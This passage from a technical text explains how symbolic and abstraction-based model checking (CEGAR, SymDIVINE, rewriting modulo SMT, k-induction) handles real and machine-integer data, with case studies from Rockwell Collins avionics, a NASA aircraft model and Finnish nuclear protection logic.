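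Suppose the real system has a run *s*₀ → *s*₁ → … → *s*ₙ that ends in a bad state. Applying α to every state gives α(*s*₀) → α(*s*₁) → … → α(*s*ₙ), a run of the abstract model that also ends in a bad state. So if the search finds no bad abstract state, the real system can't reach a bad state. An abstraction with these two properties is sound for safety.

A model built on a grid of sample values leaves out some real runs. If it contains only the scores 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, it has no counterpart for a run in which the score is 0.35, so a search that finds no violation doesn't show that this run is safe. Any violation the search does find is real, because the grid contains only real runs. With an abstraction, finding no violation in the model means there is none in the real system, but a violation in the model may be a false alarm.

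### False alarms and the refinement loop

False alarms, or spurious counterexamples, arise because an abstract step needs only one concrete state behind it. The abstract model can combine a step that is possible for one state in a group with a later step that is possible only for another. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues published in 2000, uses each false alarm to improve the model:

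1. Search the abstract model. If no bad state is reachable, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, turn the steps of the counterexample into a formula and ask a solver whether any real values can follow them.
3. If the solver returns "sat", the fault is real, and the solver's values show how it happens. If it returns "unsat", use the contradiction to find a new predicate, rebuild the model and go back to step 1.

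In the version of the spending rule where the agent can still amend an approved request, let *a* be the amount in the request and *c* the amount approved. The tool starts with no predicates about amounts and tracks only the statuses, so "approved" includes states with any values of *a* and *c*. The search reports a three-step run: request, approve, pay too much. The solver finds this run impossible, since approval sets *c* = *a* and paying too much requires *a* > *c*. The tool then adds the predicate *a* ≤ *c*, which the approval establishes and the overpayment contradicts.

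On the next search, approval leads only to states where *a* ≤ *c*, so the false alarm disappears. The tool now reports the amended payment from the worked example, and the solver returns "sat" because that fault is real. Once the engineer repairs the amendment step, the same predicate is enough to prove the property for every real amount. The tool derives this kind of condition from a failed run, while a person had to think of it in the worked example.

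Many tools derive predicates from interpolants. For an impossible run cut at some point, an interpolant is a formula that follows from the steps before the cut, contradicts the steps after it, and mentions only variables that both parts share.

The loop doesn't always end, because each new predicate may rule out only one false alarm. Suppose a program raises two counters, *m* and *n*, together any number of times, then lowers them together until *m* is zero, and we want to prove that *n* is zero too. The predicate *m* = *n* is enough to prove this, but a tool might instead add *m* = 1 and *n* = 1, then *m* = 2 and *n* = 2, and so on forever.

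### Exact sets of data

Control-explicit, data-symbolic model checking avoids these false alarms by keeping the exact set of possible values. Its developers wanted to verify Simulink diagrams, in which engineers draw control software as blocks connected by wires. The software reads new inputs at every clock tick. *Control Explicit—Data Symbolic Model Checking* (Barnat and Bauch, 2013) describes how an earlier version of their model checker, DiVinE, tried every combination of input values. With just two 16-bit inputs, each state has about 4.3 billion possible successors.

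Barnat and Bauch combine all states with the same control part, or position in the program, into one multi-state, which consists of that control part and the set of possible data. Two operations are enough to compute its successors. "Prune" removes the values that fail a condition, such as the test in an if-statement, and "apply" carries out an assignment on all the remaining values.

The set can be a formula. Mrázek, Jonáš and Barnat (2017), in *SMT Queries Decomposition and Caching in Semi-Symbolic Model Checking*, explain how this works in SymDIVINE, a checker for parallel C and C++ programs. One of their examples is a program that reads *x*, sets *y* to *x* + 5, adds 10 to *x*, and then adds 1 to *y* if *x* > *y*. Each assignment creates a new version of the variable, so the formula grows as follows:

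| Instruction | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| read *x* | nothing, as *x*₁ may have any value |
| set *y* to *x* + 5 | *y*₁ = *x*₁ + 5 |
| add 10 to *x* | *x*₂ = *x*₁ + 10 |
| the test succeeds | *x*₂ > *y*₁, then *y*₂ = *y*₁ + 1 |
| the test fails | *x*₂ ≤ *y*₁ |

The last two rows belong to different successors. For each successor, the solver checks whether the formula has a solution (an emptiness check). If it has none, no values lead to that successor, and the search drops the multi-state.

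SymDIVINE uses bit-vectors, which model fixed-width machine integers, including the way they wrap around when they get too large. For signed 32-bit integers, the test fails for exactly five values of *x*₁, from 2,147,483,638 to 2,147,483,642. Adding 10 to these goes past the largest possible integer and gives a negative number, while adding 5 does not. A proof over the real numbers would miss this case, because in ordinary arithmetic *x* + 10 is always greater than *x* + 5.

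The search also has to recognize sets it has already visited. Comparing the text of the formulas doesn't work, since different formulas can describe the same set, and in a Simulink circuit every tick adds new input variables. Let φ(*u*) and ψ(*v*) be the formulas of two multi-states with the same control part, where *u* and *v* include all old versions of the variables. The solver receives

φ(*u*) ∧ ∀*v* (ψ(*v*) → the current values in *u* and *v* differ)

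This query has a solution exactly when φ allows some current data that ψ does not. "Unsat" means that ψ allows all the data φ allows, and if the query is also "unsat" with φ and ψ swapped, the two sets are equal. The "for all" makes the query hard to solve. Mrázek and colleagues note that deciding bit-vector formulas is NP-complete without such quantifiers but PSPACE-complete with them, and experts believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder.

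### Why liveness needs equal sets

For a safety property, it is enough that an earlier set contains all the new values, because every state that the new set can lead to is then already covered. For liveness, this shortcut can produce false alarms, as one of Barnat and Bauch's example programs shows. The program reads a number *a* from 0 to 255 and subtracts 1 as long as *a* is above 10. At the start of the loop the set is 0 to 255, and after one round it is 10 to 254, which lies inside the earlier set. If the search treated the two sets as the same, its graph would contain a cycle, and the checker would report that the program may run forever, although it always stops.

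The search therefore merges multi-states only if their sets are equal. In this program that saves nothing, because the search produces 246 different sets at the start of the loop alone. Another of their programs reads *y* and adds 1 to it forever. If *y* can have any 8-bit value, adding 1 with wraparound gives the same set, so three multi-states are enough. A search that lists every value follows 256 paths, each of which repeats only after 256 rounds.

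Barnat and Bauch prove that the merged graph contains a violating cycle exactly when the original one does. Part of their proof assumes that any operation in machine arithmetic eventually restores the original value if repeated often enough. This is false for an operation such as setting a variable to zero, but the theorem still holds by a different argument. If a set is the same after going round a cycle, every value in it came from some value in the same set one round earlier. Because there are finitely many values, tracing these predecessors backwards eventually leads to a repeated value, and the part of the run between its two occurrences is a real cycle.

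That argument fails for real numbers. Suppose *x* can be any positive real, and a loop subtracts 1 as long as *x* > 1. The values that enter the loop are those above 1, and subtracting 1 from them gives exactly the original set, all the positive reals. Yet every run ends, because each starts from a finite number. So even the equality test can give false alarms about liveness when the numbers are unbounded.

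### What the experiments measured

Barnat and Bauch tested the idea on Peterson's protocol, which makes two processes take turns with a shared resource. They added an input variable with values from 0 to *r*, which a process changes while it has the resource, and checked a liveness property. Checking each value separately took almost 100 seconds for the range 0 to 140, even with 32 parallel threads. The combined search reached a range of 10,000 with the memory that the separate searches needed for a range about a hundred times smaller. The implementation stored the sets as plain lists and used no SMT solver. The experiment shows the benefit of storing the control part once for many values, but only for one protocol with one input.

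Bauch, Havel and Barnat (2016) introduced the SMT solver in their work on Simulink, *Accelerating Temporal Verification of Simulink Diagrams Using Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, which compared lists of values with bit-vector formulas. Lists were very fast for small input ranges but did not scale, while formulas scaled to any bounded range. A hybrid of the two outperformed both. The hybrid works partly by inferring facts about the circuit that the circuit's developers never stated. Bauch and colleagues describe the result as complete automatic verification without restrictions on the inputs, but the guarantee covers all inputs of a fixed machine width, not all real numbers.

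The solver queries can also become the bottleneck. Mrázek and colleagues report that SymDIVINE spent most of its time on them. If a program performs a complicated computation and then runs a loop that doesn't use or change the result, the solver must process the complicated formula again in every iteration. They split the formula into parts that share no variables, so that the solver compares smaller pieces and the tool can reuse earlier answers.

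*Symbolic Computation via Program Transformation* (2018) presents a competing tool that works without "for all" queries, and tests whether SymDIVINE's computationally demanding equality check is worthwhile. In theory, SymDIVINE should store fewer states, since its check recognizes more sets as equal. On the benchmarks that both tools finished, however, it stored 802,000 states and the competitor 93,000. The comparison comes from the competitor's own developers, but it suggests that the theoretical advantage can be small in practice. SymDIVINE's project page now lists the tool as inactive, with its functions merged into DIVINE.

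### Rewriting modulo SMT

Camilo Rocha, José Meseguer and César Muñoz developed a related method, rewriting modulo SMT, which also works with real numbers. It is usually done in Maude, a language for describing systems as rules that replace one expression with another. *Programming and Symbolic Computation in Maude* (2019) writes a symbolic state as *u* | φ, where *u* is an expression with variables and φ is a constraint on those variables. To take a step, Maude finds a rule that matches *u*, adds the rule's condition to φ, and uses a solver to check whether the new constraint has a solution.

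In this notation the repaired spending rule, leaving out the running total, has three symbolic states:

- idle | true
- pending(*a*) | *a* > 0
- approved(*a*, *c*) | *a* > 0 and *c* = *a*

Paying too much would add *a* > *c* to the last constraint, which makes it unsatisfiable. Amending a request produces pending(*b*) with *b* > 0, which differs from the existing pending state only in the name of the variable. The search needs an inclusion test to recognize this. *Symbolic Analysis and Parameter Synthesis for Time Petri Nets* (2023) uses one with the same structure as SymDIVINE's. The test looks for values that satisfy the new constraint but match no solution of the old one. Without such a test, the agent's amendments would keep the search going forever without finding anything new.

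Unlike predicate abstraction, the method produces no false alarms about reachability. The same work relies on a theorem that every symbolic run represents at least one concrete run, and that every concrete run from the starting set has a symbolic run that covers it. *Reachability Analysis for Spatial Concurrent Constraint Systems with Extrusion* (2018) uses this kind of search to look for bad states in systems where each state contains several stores of information, and lists privacy and fault tolerance among the properties one could check.

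*A rewriting-logic-with-SMT-based formal analysis and parameter synthesis framework* (2024) applies the method to time Petri nets, which, like timed automata, put time limits on steps. Maude has built-in types for the solver's Booleans, integers and reals, so a time limit can be an unknown. The analysis can look for limits that make the system behave as required, whereas a search with ordinary zones needs the limits to be fixed in advance.

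### When the search may never end

| Method | Numbers covered | Does it always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | real-valued clocks | yes |
| Predicate abstraction with refinement | any numbers the solver supports, including reals | each search ends, but the refinement loop may not |
| Control-explicit, data-symbolic search | machine integers | yes, if the control part is finite |
| Rewriting modulo SMT | integers and reals | no |

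For machine integers, a search that is guaranteed to end can still take impractically long. There are finitely many sets of 32-bit values, but a loop whose number of iterations depends on an input may produce a new set in each iteration. A program that can keep starting new threads doesn't have a finite control part.

With real numbers, a small change to the model can decide whether the search ends. If the three symbolic states above also include the running total *s*, then *s* = 0 at the start. After one payment *s* is above 0 and at most 1,000, and after two payments it lies in the same range. The inclusion test therefore succeeds, and the search ends with a proof of the budget limit for any number of payments. If the engineer also records the number of payments, that number can grow without limit because amounts can be arbitrarily small, so every payment produces a state with a new count.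 The budget limit still holds, but this search never ends and so can't prove it. Predicate abstraction with the single predicate *s* ≤ 1,000 proves it at once because the abstraction leaves out the count.

No general method can remove this problem. A system with two unbounded counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero can simulate any computer program, so no procedure can decide for every such system whether it reaches a bad state.

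## Flight control software at Rockwell Collins

A single search over both a design's modes and its real-number values may never end. In the 2000s Rockwell Collins, an American maker of aircraft electronics, avoided this by dividing its designs into components. It checked the parts made of modes and switches with a finite-state model checker, and the parts made of arithmetic with a checker built on an SMT solver.

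### From one diagram to several tools

Aircraft engineers often draw control software in Simulink or SCADE, two similar commercial tools, and generate the code from the diagrams. Verification teams used to rewrite these diagrams by hand in a model checker's language, which took time and left doubt about whether the two versions matched. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota therefore built translators that work directly from the diagrams.

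Miller (2009), in *Bridging the Gap Between Model-Based Development and Model Checking*, explains how the translation works. The first stage turns the diagram into Lustre, a language for programs that read their inputs at each clock tick and compute their outputs and next state in one indivisible step. A series of passes then rewrites the Lustre program, each preserving its meaning while bringing it closer to the target tool's language. Generating simple C code takes about a dozen passes, and generating input for NuSMV, the finite-state checker, takes more than sixty. Some of these passes only make the model easier to check, and they cut the checking time for one model from over 29 hours to less than a second. Other targets include the SMT-based checker Prover and two theorem provers, which check proofs that a person has guided.

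A mistranslated block could hide a fault, so any proof also depends on the translator being correct. Simulink has no complete formal definition, so the translators had to use a fixed meaning for the subset that developers of safety-critical systems use. In *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Miller considers this a workable substitute for a published definition, especially if the generated code follows the same meaning.

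### Finite logic in NuSMV

NuSMV is a finite-state symbolic checker. It stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams instead of listing each state as an explicit-state checker does, which is necessary here because one component in these studies has 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. Both kinds of checker establish the reachable-state guarantee for a finite model, and neither accepts real-valued inputs, so the division of labour is the same with either. Large numeric ranges are also a problem, and Miller warns that even a handful of integers can make a checker based on decision diagrams ineffective.

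The table combines Miller's figures for four studies with a running time from *Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process* (Whalen, Cofer and colleagues, 2008).

| Component | Checker | Size | Properties | Errors | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode logic of the FCS 5000 flight control system | NuSMV | 36 modes, 488 transitions | not given | 26 | seconds |
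| Window manager of the ADGS-2100 cockpit displays | NuSMV | 16,117 blocks; up to 1.5 × 10³⁷ states per component | 563 | 98 | about 20 seconds per property |
| Redundancy manager of an unmanned aircraft | NuSMV | 169 blocks; up to 6 × 10¹³ states per component | 62 | 12 | 7 minutes in total |
| Effector blender of a similar aircraft | Prover | over 2,000 blocks | not given | 5 | not given |

The mode logic determines which flight modes are active. Its five diagrams are easy to follow separately, but the most interesting requirements link two of them. For example, the vertical mode must not be "Approach" unless the lateral mode already is. NuSMV found 17 of the 26 errors, and people found the other nine while modeling the requirements and preparing the properties.

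The window manager sends information to the cockpit's display panels and, after a failure, moves the most critical information to a suitable panel. One requirement is that an available panel always shows some application. For the left panel, the NuSMV property is `AG(LEFT_DU_AVAILABLE -> LEFT_DU_APPLICATION != BLANK)`, where AG means "in every reachable state". At first only the model-checking specialists ran these checks. Once the translation was automatic and took only minutes, the product's developers began writing their own properties, and by the end they were checking them several times a day. Whalen and colleagues report 573 properties and Cofer, Whalen and Miller report 593, but both report 98 errors.

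### Model checking compared with testing

The redundancy manager combines the readings of three copies of a sensor and stops using a copy that disagrees with the other two. The system must not declare a sensor failed for disagreeing in a single frame (one clock tick). NuSMV found a violation, because the design counted all three sensors' disagreements with one counter. Suppose three bad frames in a row count as a failure. Sensor A disagrees for two frames and recovers, and then sensor B disagrees for one. The counter reaches three, and the system declares B failed after a single bad frame. The repaired design has a separate counter for each sensor.

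NuSMV can't handle floating-point numbers, so the team substituted simpler types for the sensor readings. This substitution can be harmless for the failure logic. With a tolerance of 1, whole-number readings from 0 to 4 produce every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement among three sensors. But checking only those readings can't prove that the combined reading is right for every real input.

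The US Air Force funded this study partly to compare model checking with testing. A second team, at Lockheed Martin, tested the same logic against the same requirements. It spent almost 50% more time than the model-checking team and found no errors. Storm (2009), in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*, explains that the tests were not comprehensive, and that the errors found by model checking involved intermittent or nearly simultaneous failures, which are infeasible to test on the whole system.

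The comparison probably overstates the advantage of model checking. Storm estimates that a comprehensive test programme would have found three of the six errors that received a severity rating. None of the six was serious enough to affect flight safety. Of the other six, two led to changes in the requirements, one was redundant, and three concerned requirements that the demonstration system didn't yet implement.

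Running NuSMV took a tiny part of the total effort, which Whalen and colleagues put at 399.8 hours. About two thirds of those hours went into extending the translators. The comparison with testing excludes that work, as well as the testing team's own investment in tools. When Lockheed Martin later supplied a revised design with ten more requirements, the analysis took only about eight hours, and six of the new properties failed because of a single logic error.

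### How k-induction works

SMT-based checkers for such designs use k-induction to prove properties of systems with infinitely many states. For a property *P* and a chosen number *k*, the solver checks two conditions:

1. *P* holds in the first *k* states of every run.
2. Whenever *P* holds in *k* successive states, reachable or not, it also holds in the state after them.

With *k* = 1, this is ordinary induction. To see what a larger *k* adds, suppose a controller stores two limits for the rudder angle, one active and one in reserve, and swaps them at every step. The active limit starts at 10 degrees and the reserve at 20. The claim is that the active limit never exceeds 30 degrees.

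The check fails at *k* = 1. The solver returns a state in which the active limit is 10 and the reserve is 50. The claim holds in that state but fails after the swap, when the active limit becomes 50. The failure is a false alarm because no run reaches the state the solver returned.

The first condition holds at *k* = 2 because the active limit is 10 and then 20. For the second condition, let the first of two successive states have active limit *a* and reserve *b*. The swap makes *b* active in the second state, so assuming the claim in both states gives *a* ≤ 30 and *b* ≤ 30. The next swap makes *a* active again, so the claim also holds in the third state. The solver returns "unsat" for the negated claim, which proves the claim for every real *a* and *b* and any number of steps.

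A larger *k* doesn't always help. If the controller may also skip a swap, the check fails for every *k* because the solver can insert skipped swaps, just as it could insert amendments in the spending rule. The engineer must then strengthen the claim by adding that the reserve limit is at most 30. Miller considers SMT-based checkers harder to use than NuSMV because developers must write properties that induction can prove.

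### The effector blender

The effector blender computes the commands for an aircraft's six control surfaces. At each step it reads 32 floating-point numbers and a 3 × 6 matrix. Prover has decision procedures for linear arithmetic over the reals, but the team didn't use them here, because much of the blender's arithmetic is nonlinear. Real numbers also can't overflow or underflow, so a proof over the reals could have missed these faults in the floating-point code.

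The team instead converted the floating-point numbers to fixed-point numbers, using a scaling factor from the designers, and then to integers, which Prover could check with its bit-level procedures. The conversion loses precision. With a scaling factor of 100, 0.126 and 0.127 could both become 13. A passed check on the integer model therefore does not guarantee that the property holds in the original, and Miller calls the results unsound. The method still helped with debugging, because engineers could simulate each violation in the original model to see whether it was real. The five errors count as real findings, but the study did not establish any guarantee for the original blender over continuous inputs or reachable states.

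The team also had to check a weaker property, because the requirements described the blender and the aircraft together and a model of both was too large for Prover. After consulting the designers, the team checked whether each of the six commands stayed between upper and lower limits that the software computes as it runs, though a command within these limits can still be wrong for the manoeuvre.

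The blender alone was too large to check at once. The team divided it into several levels of components, checked the lowest ones with Prover, and combined the results in simple hand proofs. Miller explains in his retrospective that the budget didn't cover using a theorem prover for this last step.

### When separate proofs add up

The redundancy manager and the effector blender came from two similar aircraft, and their separate results did not amount to a proof about either aircraft. To combine such results, engineers must prove properties of the signals passing between the components.

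Mode logic may compare the aircraft's altitude with a preselected altitude plus a margin. Whalen and colleagues recommend moving such a comparison into a separate component, so that the mode logic receives only a true-or-false input. They report that this form of manual predicate abstraction can cut the analysis from hours to seconds. NuSMV checks both values of the input at every step, which covers all altitudes, provided that the other component computes the comparison correctly and the mode logic reads the result at the intended step.

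Often a proof works only under an assumption about the inputs. Let *A*₁ be the assumptions about the inputs of the first part and *G*₁ the property proved of it under those assumptions, and define *A*₂ and *G*₂ likewise for the second part. Let *E* describe the environment and *S* be the claim about the whole aircraft. Three implications are then needed:

- *E* ∧ *G*₂ → *A*₁
- *E* ∧ *G*₁ → *A*₂
- *E* ∧ *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ → *S*

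For example, suppose the mode logic has one input for "above 10,000 feet" and another for "above 20,000 feet". NuSMV will also check the case where the second is true and the first is false, which may cause a false alarm. The engineer can exclude this case by assuming that the second input implies the first. An SMT solver can prove the assumption for every real-valued altitude, because any number above 20,000 is also above 10,000. But if the inputs come from different altimeters, a faulty one can make the assumption false.

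The three implications aren't enough if the assumptions are circular. Suppose one part keeps *x* ≤ 30 as long as *y* ≤ 30, and the other keeps *y* ≤ 30 as long as *x* ≤ 30. Both statements are true when *x* and *y* are 50, so together they don't prove that either value stays within its limit. The reasoning is valid, by induction over the steps, if one part relies only on the other's value from the previous step and the starting values are within the limit. For the blender, Miller relied on Simulink's ban on cyclic dependencies between the blocks in question.

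Whalen and colleagues first ran NuSMV on the redundancy manager without any assumptions about its inputs. When a counterexample depended on impossible inputs, they preferred to change the design to handle them, and added an assumption only if there was no good way to do that. They warn that contradictory assumptions leave no states to check, so every property passes. Assumptions that are too narrow exclude inputs the real system may receive. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed after engineers reused control software from Ariane 4 with an assumption about lateral velocity that no longer held.

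Timing also makes verification difficult, because most aircraft systems consist of several computers that each run in regular steps but exchange messages with delays. Miller writes that verification seemed limited to individual components or to some aspect of the whole system, and calls for much better tools to combine the results.

Rockwell Collins later automated some of this work for components that engineers had verified separately. In the company's *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), checking the whole model of a drug infusion pump at once took more than an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties, while analyzing it component by component took 4 minutes and 33 seconds.

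### NASA's Transport Class Model

In a NASA study, *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) tested the limits of this approach on a larger system they hadn't designed. The system was the Transport Class Model, a twin-engine airliner simulator with about 5,700 Simulink blocks. They concentrated on guidance and control and used PKind, a k-induction checker for Lustre. PKind handled the mode logic and the real-valued control in the same language, so they didn't need separate tools.

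The team started with 88 requirements and derived 20 safety properties from them. It left stability and manoeuvrability to classical mathematics. The results were as follows:

- The team proved 11 properties directly, in about two seconds each on average.
- Six properties needed a proof by component, because PKind had failed on them even with a limit of five hours.
- Three concerned functions that the simulator didn't contain, so the team could not prove them.

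Two other checkers also failed on the six harder properties. Brat and colleagues think it most plausible that these properties, like the rudder example with skipped swaps, are not k-inductive for any *k*.

One of the six was that the guidance system can climb at a defined rate. The controls only issue commands, so the team restated this in terms of the flight path angle, the angle at which the aircraft climbs or descends. When the pilot has selected the mode for this angle and the stick is neutral, the pitch command must rise if the angle is too low and fall if it is too high. The proof combines four smaller properties:

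1. In that mode, with the stick neutral, the mode logic engages the angle controller.
2. If the pilot hasn't selected altitude mode, the mode logic keeps the altitude controller disengaged.
3. A disengaged altitude controller outputs zero.
4. An engaged angle controller moves the pitch command in the right direction for the angle it receives.

The angle controller receives the sum of the selected angle and the altitude controller's output. Properties 2 and 3 make that output zero, so the sum equals the selected angle, and properties 1 and 4 give the required response. In the model the team first received, some disabled components, including the altitude controller, still produced output, which the team corrected before the proof. The team also used a Lustre program to express the argument that combines the four properties, whereas the Rockwell Collins team had combined the blender's results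 by hand. The argument covers selected angles between 1 and 10.

The proof assumes that the right pitch command has the right physical effect, so it doesn't establish that the aircraft climbs. Aerospace experts confirmed this assumption, but nobody proved it formally. Only eight of the properties needed no assumptions about physics. In a project of about three person-months, the team spent half a month on these assumptions and about a fifth of a month on the verification.

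Brat and colleagues represented trigonometric functions as uninterpreted functions, which are required only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. If a property holds for every such function, it also holds for sine. But a counterexample may use an impossible value, such as sin(x) = 5, so the team added constraints to exclude such cases. The proof is valid only if these constraints are true of the real function. It does not cover floating-point rounding, because the Lustre programs use real numbers.

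Nonlinear arithmetic was still a problem five years later. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) applied NASA tools to ten public models, including a sensor monitor and a small effector blender of 75 blocks. They analysed most of the requirements and say that analysing the models by component made this possible at scale. The SMT solvers had difficulty with trigonometric functions and square roots.

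## Nuclear plant protection logic in Finland

In a nuclear plant, instrumentation and control systems read the sensors, compare the readings with limits and shut the reactor down if necessary. VTT, a state-owned research centre in Finland, has checked the logic of such systems with NuSMV since 2008, for the Finnish regulator and for plant operators. Rockwell Collins had used a second checker for arithmetic that NuSMV couldn't handle. VTT instead reduced each measurement to a few values by hand, and later tried the same kind of model with real numbers.

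Pakonen (2021), in *Model-checking I&C logics*, counts 66 confirmed design faults up to 2020. They come from the new reactor Olkiluoto 3, the replacement of old control systems at Loviisa, and the early design of a planned plant, Hanhikivi 1. In 22 cases the logic could act when no action was needed, which the industry calls spurious actuation. Twenty faults depended on the timing of events to within milliseconds. At Loviisa the results led to changes in the reactor trip system and the power control system. Pakonen writes that model checking has become standard industry practice in Finland.

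Suppliers draw the logic as diagrams of blocks that compare, delay, store or vote on signals. The code inside the blocks is often proprietary, so VTT's analysts write their own NuSMV version of each block from the supplier's description. A mistake in their version could hide a fault in the design. To reduce that risk, they check each block against its own properties, or two analysts write the same block independently and compare the results.

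### One pressure reading, by hand and over the reals

In VTT's NuSMV models a measurement is an integer. The analyst may have to limit it to a few chosen values to keep the number of states down, as Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021), in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation*, explain. Suppose the logic shuts the reactor down when a pressure exceeds 70 bar, a limit that appears in Buzhinsky and Pakonen (2020), in *Timed model checking of fault-tolerant nuclear I&C systems*. Suppose also that another block, invented for this example, tells the operators that the pressure is normal as long as it is below 75 bar. The two signals should never be on together. An analyst who has only the trip limit in mind picks one value on each side of it:

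```
MODULE main
VAR
  pressure : {60, 80};
DEFINE
  trip   := pressure > 70;
  normal := pressure < 75;
INVARSPEC !(trip & normal);
```

NuSMV finds no violation, since only `normal` is true at 60 bar and only `trip` at 80. At 72 bar both would be true.

NuSMV's successor, nuXmv, also accepts real numbers. For models that use them, it relies on the SMT solver MathSAT5, according to *The nuXmv model checker*, the project page of FBK, the Italian institute that develops it. The analyst changes only one line of the model, to `pressure : real;`. The solver then finds a real number above 70 and below 75, such as 72. If the designer lowers the second limit to 70, no such number exists, and the property holds for every real pressure in every cycle.

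A careful analyst could have found this fault without real numbers, because the values 60, 70, 72, 75 and 80 cover every outcome of the two comparisons. But the analyst would have to trace the signal through the whole diagram and collect every limit that a block compares it with. One published fault appears when a reading falls from above 10 to below 8 within a single cycle. That fault could not occur in a model where the reading can only be 9 or 11.

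Arithmetic blocks are harder to cover. For example, a block might raise an alarm when the pressure rises by more than 5 bar in one cycle. Of the five values in the model, the nearest to 60 is 70, so the modelled pressure can't leave 60 without setting off the alarm. If every run starts at 60, the model passes a check that the reactor never trips before the alarm sounds. But a real pressure can rise from 60 to 64, 68 and then 72, and trip the reactor without an alarm.

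In *Model-checking infinite-state nuclear safety I&C systems with nuXmv* (2021), Antti Pakonen changed models from industrial projects to use real numbers. He warns that the manual abstraction can mask actual design issues. He found the analysis times "still manageable" after the change, which doesn't mean that the real-number models ran as fast as the finite ones.

*Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, a collection by Pakonen, includes one fault from that study. The model has 58 blocks and, in its finite version, 6.1 × 10³² reachable states. The function adjusts a measured level by a stored ratio and should act when the result exceeds an allowed level by 5%. After a restart, the logic uses a preset zero for at least ten seconds. The adjusted level then stays below the allowed one, so the function can't act, however high the measured level is. NuSMV, which found all the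 faults in the collection, found this one despite the hand-picked values. With a real-number model, the finding would cover every real value of the measured level, not just those on a list.

### A setpoint from failed sensors

Another fault in the collection could make a controller send a spurious "close" command. The model has 73 blocks and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ reachable states, but five blocks are enough to reproduce the fault.

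When control comes on, the logic stores the current measurement and uses it as the setpoint, the value that the controller tries to maintain. The measurement comes from four sensors. A selection block takes the second-largest valid reading, so a single high reading can't decide the outcome. Each signal also carries a fault bit, which is on when its value is unreliable. If too many readings are invalid, the selection block outputs a preset zero with the fault bit on. NuSMV returned this run:

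| Cycle | Sensor readings | Control | Selection block | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | too many invalid | off | 0, marked faulty | 0, copied from the selection block |
| 2 | valid and above zero | comes on | a valid reading | 0, held from cycle 1 |

When control comes on, the memory block holds the value from the previous cycle. The controller compares a positive measurement with a setpoint of zero and commands the actuator to close. The analyst had checked that the setpoint is never zero while the controller is on, assuming that a valid measurement is never zero.

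This fault was caused by the order of events and hardly depends on the exact readings. It occurs only if the system starts with invalid readings and, just after that, the sensors recover in the same cycle in which control comes on. Any positive reading then gives the same result, so a model with just two readings, zero and a positive value, would be enough to find the fault. Pakonen and colleagues think the scenario is hard to detect by testing or simulation, because restarts are rare and the two events are unrelated. They don't assess how relevant the faults they report are to safety, and they note that some may be purely theoretical.

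They also give a more general property that would have caught it: the setpoint can be *n* only if a valid measurement has at some point been *n*. In a finite model, the analyst checks this for each allowed value. Over the reals, the analyst can declare *n* as an unknown constant, and the solver covers all values at once.

For comparison, a 19-block model in the same collection wrongly sends START and STOP together when two sensors read low and two others read high. This fault requires no earlier event, so an SMT query about a single cycle could find it.

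### Checks that a finite model makes easier

Pakonen's study with nuXmv also reports that the algorithms for infinite-state models don't support certain useful types of property, such as those about branching and endless runs. A finite model can make it possible to check these properties.

In one VTT model, a rapid series of back-and-forth commands from the operator leaves the signal DONE on forever. Checking the property `AG EF !DONE` reveals this. EF means "some run from here leads to", so the property requires that DONE can still turn off from every reachable state. Requiring that DONE *will* turn off would be too strict, since the operator may never give the command for it.

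A finite-state checker can test this property by working backwards:

1. Start with the set of all states in which DONE is off.
2. Add every state from which one step leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. Check that the set contains every reachable state.

Step 3 must end because there are finitely many states to add, about 22 million reachable ones in this model. It may never end if the variables are real-valued. Suppose a block lowers a stored value by 1 in each cycle and releases DONE when the value reaches zero or less. Each round of step 2 then adds only the values up to one unit higher, so the rounds never end if the value has no upper limit.

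A single run can't refute the property, because a violation is a state from which no run switches DONE off. FBK lists bounded model checking, k-induction and abstraction refinement among nuXmv's engines for infinite-state models. These methods look for one bad run or prove that none exists, so they don't directly check a property that depends on every way a run could continue.

Endless runs are a problem for a different reason. Searching for loops works in a finite model but can miss endless runs over the reals. Suppose a controller halves the gap between a measurement and its target in every cycle, starting from 8, and the claim is that the gap eventually becomes zero. If the gap is an integer and halving rounds down, it goes 8, 4, 2, 1, 0 and the claim is true. Over the reals the gap never reaches zero, so the claim is false, but a search for a loop can't find the run that refutes it because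 that run never repeats a state. Some liveness properties can still be proved over the reals. One method is k-liveness, which Cavada and colleagues describe in their paper presenting nuXmv as counting how often a condition can become true and finding a limit on that number.

Without the branching checks, VTT would have missed few faults, since properties of the form AG EF revealed only two of the 66. An analyst can also replace such a check with a safety property, for example that a signal never stays on for more than *n* cycles. This works well for a function that should switch itself off after 30 minutes, but it gives false alarms for a signal that may rightly stay on until an operator resets it.

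### Time as a count of cycles

VTT's NuSMV models simplify time as well as measurements. NuSMV has no clocks, so a timer block becomes a counter. *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2019) describes a timer that adds 1 to its count in each cycle while its input is on and switches its output on when the count reaches 2. A cycle in these models has no fixed length in seconds. If each cycle lasted 50 milliseconds, a ten-second delay would need a counter that goes up to 200, which would add many states.

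Measuring time in cycles is reasonable for a single controller, but a reactor protection system has several, and their cycles don't line up. VTT's case study follows a proposed American version of the Olkiluoto 3 design, which has four identical divisions in separate rooms. Each division has one computer that processes its sensors and another that takes a vote among all four divisions. A message between computers can arrive at any moment within a range, so a model in which every message takes exactly one cycle leaves out most of the possible runs. VTT's earlier NuSMV models therefore let a message take a varying number of cycles, up to a limit, but they still couldn't express a requirement in milliseconds.

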